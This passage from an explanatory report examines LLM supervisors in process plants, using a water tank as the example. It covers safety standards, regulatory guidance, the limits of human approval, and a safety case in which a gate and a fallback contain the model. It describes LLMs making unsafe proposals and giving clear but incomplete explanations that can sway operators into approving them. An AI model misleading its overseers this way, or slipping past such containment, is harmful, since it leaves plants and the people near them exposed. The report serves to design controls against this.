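The standard also requires plants, after startup, to compare the SIS's actual failures and number of demands with the figures that engineers assumed in the design. The assessment team must include at least one senior person from outside the design project. Any change to the SIS, other than a like-for-like replacement, needs a documented review and approval. A hosted model that its owner can update without notice would break this last rule. A fixed copy would satisfy it, but the development problem would remain.

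### An LLM outside the safety system

Most designs put the LLM in the supervisory layer, where its errors can still trigger the safety instrumented system (SIS) more often. Engineers are not allowed to assume that an ordinary control system will trigger the SIS less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same figure. If a safety argument depends on a lower rate, HSE treats the control system as safety-related.

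An LLM that makes a decision every five minutes meets that figure only if fewer than one decision in 1.2 million causes a demand. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and the gate accepts 5% of those, the tank's trip will face about five demands a year, whereas its designers assumed one in ten years. The trip then leaves the low-demand class, so engineers have to rate it by dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 allows 0.000001 to 0.00001 per hour, and each higher level allows a tenth as many.

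IEC also allows engineers to claim only a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for an ordinary control system used as a layer of protection. A gate that runs on ordinary control equipment would presumably come under the same limit, so a safety argument could not rely on it to stop 95% of unsafe proposals, even if it did so in tests. To claim more, engineers would have to build the gate to the safety standard. That is realistic for a fixed limit on the tank's inflow, but much harder for a digital twin of a distillation column.

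### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main international document on this subject is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on a safety function. The examples here apply those levels to the tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
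|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system | An LLM decides when to trip the pump |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | An LLM writes the trip's program |
| C | Outside, with an indirect effect | An LLM sets the inflow and changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside, with no effect because of segregation | An LLM summarises exported records |

TR 5469 also has three technology classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to TR 5469, most deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, but it does not assign LLMs specifically to a class. A general-purpose LLM today seems more likely to fall in Class III.

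If so, there is no accepted route for using an LLM at levels A to C, which would include a supervisor that can affect the demand rate. A plant's best option is probably to aim for level D by confining the LLM so tightly that none of its proposals can add to the demands on the SIS. The gate and fallback would have to provide that confinement, so the safety argument would be about them.

A technical report only provides information, but its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a comment period on it in April 2026.

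Voting has also closed on a third edition of IEC 61508, and the proof came back on 13 November (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. In the draft scope on BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* page, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. The draft scope has no such provision for Class III software, although engineers can still give a SIL to the hardware that runs it. A supplier could therefore sell a SIL-rated computer running an LLM, but the rating would provide no evidence about the LLM's decisions.

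According to IEC (2026), the new software part contains requirements on regression testing and offline development tools, which are relevant to LLMs that write safety programs. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 already required an assessment of offline development tools. Writing safety programs is a more promising use of LLMs than the others, because engineers can inspect and verify the finished program.

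### The cybersecurity agencies' guidance

The most direct official advice on LLMs in plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies, from seven countries, conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because AI can be unreliable and can hallucinate. They expect plants to use predictive models in the control layers and LLMs mainly in business networks, perhaps on exported plant data.

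The guidance is voluntary and does not ban LLM supervisors. For active control, it advises plants to limit what AI does without a human in the loop. It also advises them to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need. On present evidence, that makes an LLM supervisor hard to justify, given how well conventional control did in Alhazmi's and Rosenthal's simulations.

Plants should also set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to a person. The agencies give no numbers, but for the tank, a threshold might be two late answers in a row or three rejected proposals in an hour. Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, then move to realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then to the working plant. Logs should record the AI's inputs, outputs and times under an identity clearly distinct from any person or other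 machine. Otherwise, an investigator might be unable to tell whether the LLM or the operator opened a valve.

CISA and its partners also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. This works for an LLM that only gives advice, but one that writes setpoints needs a return path, which the gate has to protect.

### European law

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the design, build in automatic logging and demonstrate adequate accuracy and robustness. They must also make human oversight possible, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

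In 2026 the EU postponed these duties and narrowed their scope. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those for critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. AI that only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. An LLM that chooses setpoints to reduce a waterworks' electricity costs might therefore be exempt, but not if those setpoints could cause a tank of treatment chemicals to overflow.

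Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the EU AI Act where fewer obligations apply directly. The European Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says they must apply from 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027, a date set by a 2023 correction. It already covers software that acts as a safety component, according to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, so machine builders cannot wait until 2028 to consider the safety of such software.

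### Can a person catch a bad proposal?

The agencies, the AI Act and most vendors rely on a person to stop errors that the software misses. According to HSE, engineers making a safety argument typically assume that an operator fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, and may assume 1 in 100 if exceptional care goes into alarms, instructions and training. These are planning figures for responses to alarms, not measurements of people reviewing AI proposals. The simulated-plant studies of LLMs tested models and gates without a human approver, so they don't provide a better figure.

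An LLM that proposes a change every five minutes needs 288 approvals a day. If 1% of its proposals are unsafe and the operator misses a tenth of those, an unsafe action reaches the plant about every three and a half days. Even if the operator misses only 1% of them, which is HSE's best figure, it happens about every five weeks.

Reviewing a proposal may also be harder than answering an alarm. For alarms that count as safety measures, HSE wants the response to be written down, simple, obvious and always the same, and the alarm system to be independent of the control system. An LLM's proposals vary in form and content, and the operator may see them beside the same faulty reading that the model used. Even the usual tenfold credit for risk reduction would be optimistic for this kind of approval.

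Time also limits human approval. The quickest pump failure in *OperAItor* stops the plant in about seven minutes. The monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm the failure, and GPT-5 nano with the digital twin took nearly two more minutes on average. That leaves a person about three minutes to notice, check and approve the model's proposal, or no time at all if the system uses Qwen3 with the full set of gates.

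Operators would rarely have those three minutes free of other work. An operator making 200 manual interventions an hour, a rate in line with Honeywell's account of upsets, has 18 seconds for each on average. Alhazmi's models proposed many needless interventions, and an operator would have to refuse each one, so the LLM can add to this load.

A good explanation may make it harder for the operator to refuse a command. The LLM could justify an inflow of 0.9 by writing that the tank's reserve is low for the evening peak and that the pump is well within its range. Both statements could be true, but the operator would not learn from them that the tank overflows in 48 seconds. TR 5469 warns that an AI system's explanation of its decision can be clear and coherent but still wrong or incomplete. In Xia's production-system test, raters thought well of GPT-4o's reasons on unexpected events, even though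 more than half of its commands did not match the reference answers.

A more useful screen would show the predicted water level and the time left before it reaches the limit, both calculated without the LLM. TR 5469 suggests a "what if" simulation to support a human supervisor.

People can also err by rejecting good advice. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) discusses both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection among engineers who use LLMs on safety-critical systems. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious autonomous car because they have not noticed black ice. CISA also warns that operators who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

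A plant could measure its own approval rate instead of assuming one. Instructors would mix proposals known to be unsafe with ordinary ones in a training simulator, vary the number of alarms, and count how many proposals operators wrongly approve and wrongly reject. The unsafe proposals would have to be rare and plausible, or operators would learn to expect them.

### Acting without waiting for approval

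If a person needs three minutes to approve an action and the plant allows only two, requiring approval prevents the action from being taken in time. The alternative is bounded autonomy, in which engineers approve a short list of actions in advance, such as starting a standby pump, and the software may take them at once and inform the operator afterwards. Plants already let safety trips act without permission. In Alhazmi's simulations, there were far fewer shutdowns when LLMs acted within fixed bounds than when the basic control loops ran alone.

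However, these examples support fast automation, which does not have to be an LLM. A trip runs a fixed program that engineers have verified. Alhazmi's nine-rule script and the plant's conventional control system also acted without approval, and neither had a shutdown in the same tests. Operators are most overloaded during unusual upsets, which tests also cover least. An operator who has been watching an autonomous system may also have to take over just as it fails.

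The reply seems right for actions that a simple rule can choose, such as starting a standby pump. It is weaker when the hard part is working out what has gone wrong, because Alhazmi's LLMs diagnosed far more faults correctly than the script did. Conventional automation could therefore take the urgent protective step, giving the LLM time to propose a repair and the operator time to check it. Letting the LLM act alone would be easiest to defend for slow, reversible changes, but a person usually has time to check those.

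### The safety case

A plant has to justify the safety of the complete system, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument that breaks one main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and records the assumptions behind them. Zheng and colleagues stress that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the complete system stays within its limits or fails safely.

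For the tank, the main claim might be that it will overflow no more than once in 2,000 years. It could rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The LLM can reach the pump only through the gate | Network inspection and attempted bypasses |
| The gate accepts only inflows from which the fallback can still keep the level below 3.0 m | Proof of the rule, with allowances for sensor error and pump delay |
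| The fallback works from every state the gate permits | Proof on a tank model, and trials with the real pump |
| The trip faces at most one demand in ten years | Hazard analysis, then counts from operation |
| The trip fails on at most 0.5% of demands and shares no equipment with the LLM | Regular trip tests and a review of common causes |

The table contains no claim that the LLM is accurate, because the gate and fallback have to work for any proposal, as in the bound by Wan and colleagues. If the argument relies on the operator, it needs another claim, supported by evidence, that operators reject unsafe proposals often enough and soon enough.

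The demand rate takes years to confirm. A first year without a trip is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three demands a year. But if the assumed rate were right, two trips in that year would have a probability of only about 0.5%. Engineers can check the assumed rate sooner by also counting gate rejections and high-level alarms.

A proof that covers every possible proposal still holds when the model changes. Engineers still have to repeat the tests of response time, unsafe proposals and rejections. They also have to repeat the operator trials, since a more fluent model may be more persuasive. The same tests are needed after a change of host, sampling setting or prompt. Adding one number to the plant summary corrected Alhazmi's failed grade changes, and an equally small edit could do harm.

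A change to the plant affects more of the argument. If a new side pipe lowers the tank's safe level to 2.9 m, the LLM may need only a new number in its prompt, but engineers have to revisit the hazard analysis, the gate's rule, the digital twin, the fallback proof and the trip setting.

A model update does not change the SIS, so the plant's procedure for SIS changes might not cover it. The safety case should therefore list the approved model and prompt versions among its assumptions. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend keeping versioned specifications of what each component assumes and provides, and updating them when the model or its operating conditions change. The gate can enforce part of this by rejecting any proposal made with an unapproved model or prompt version.
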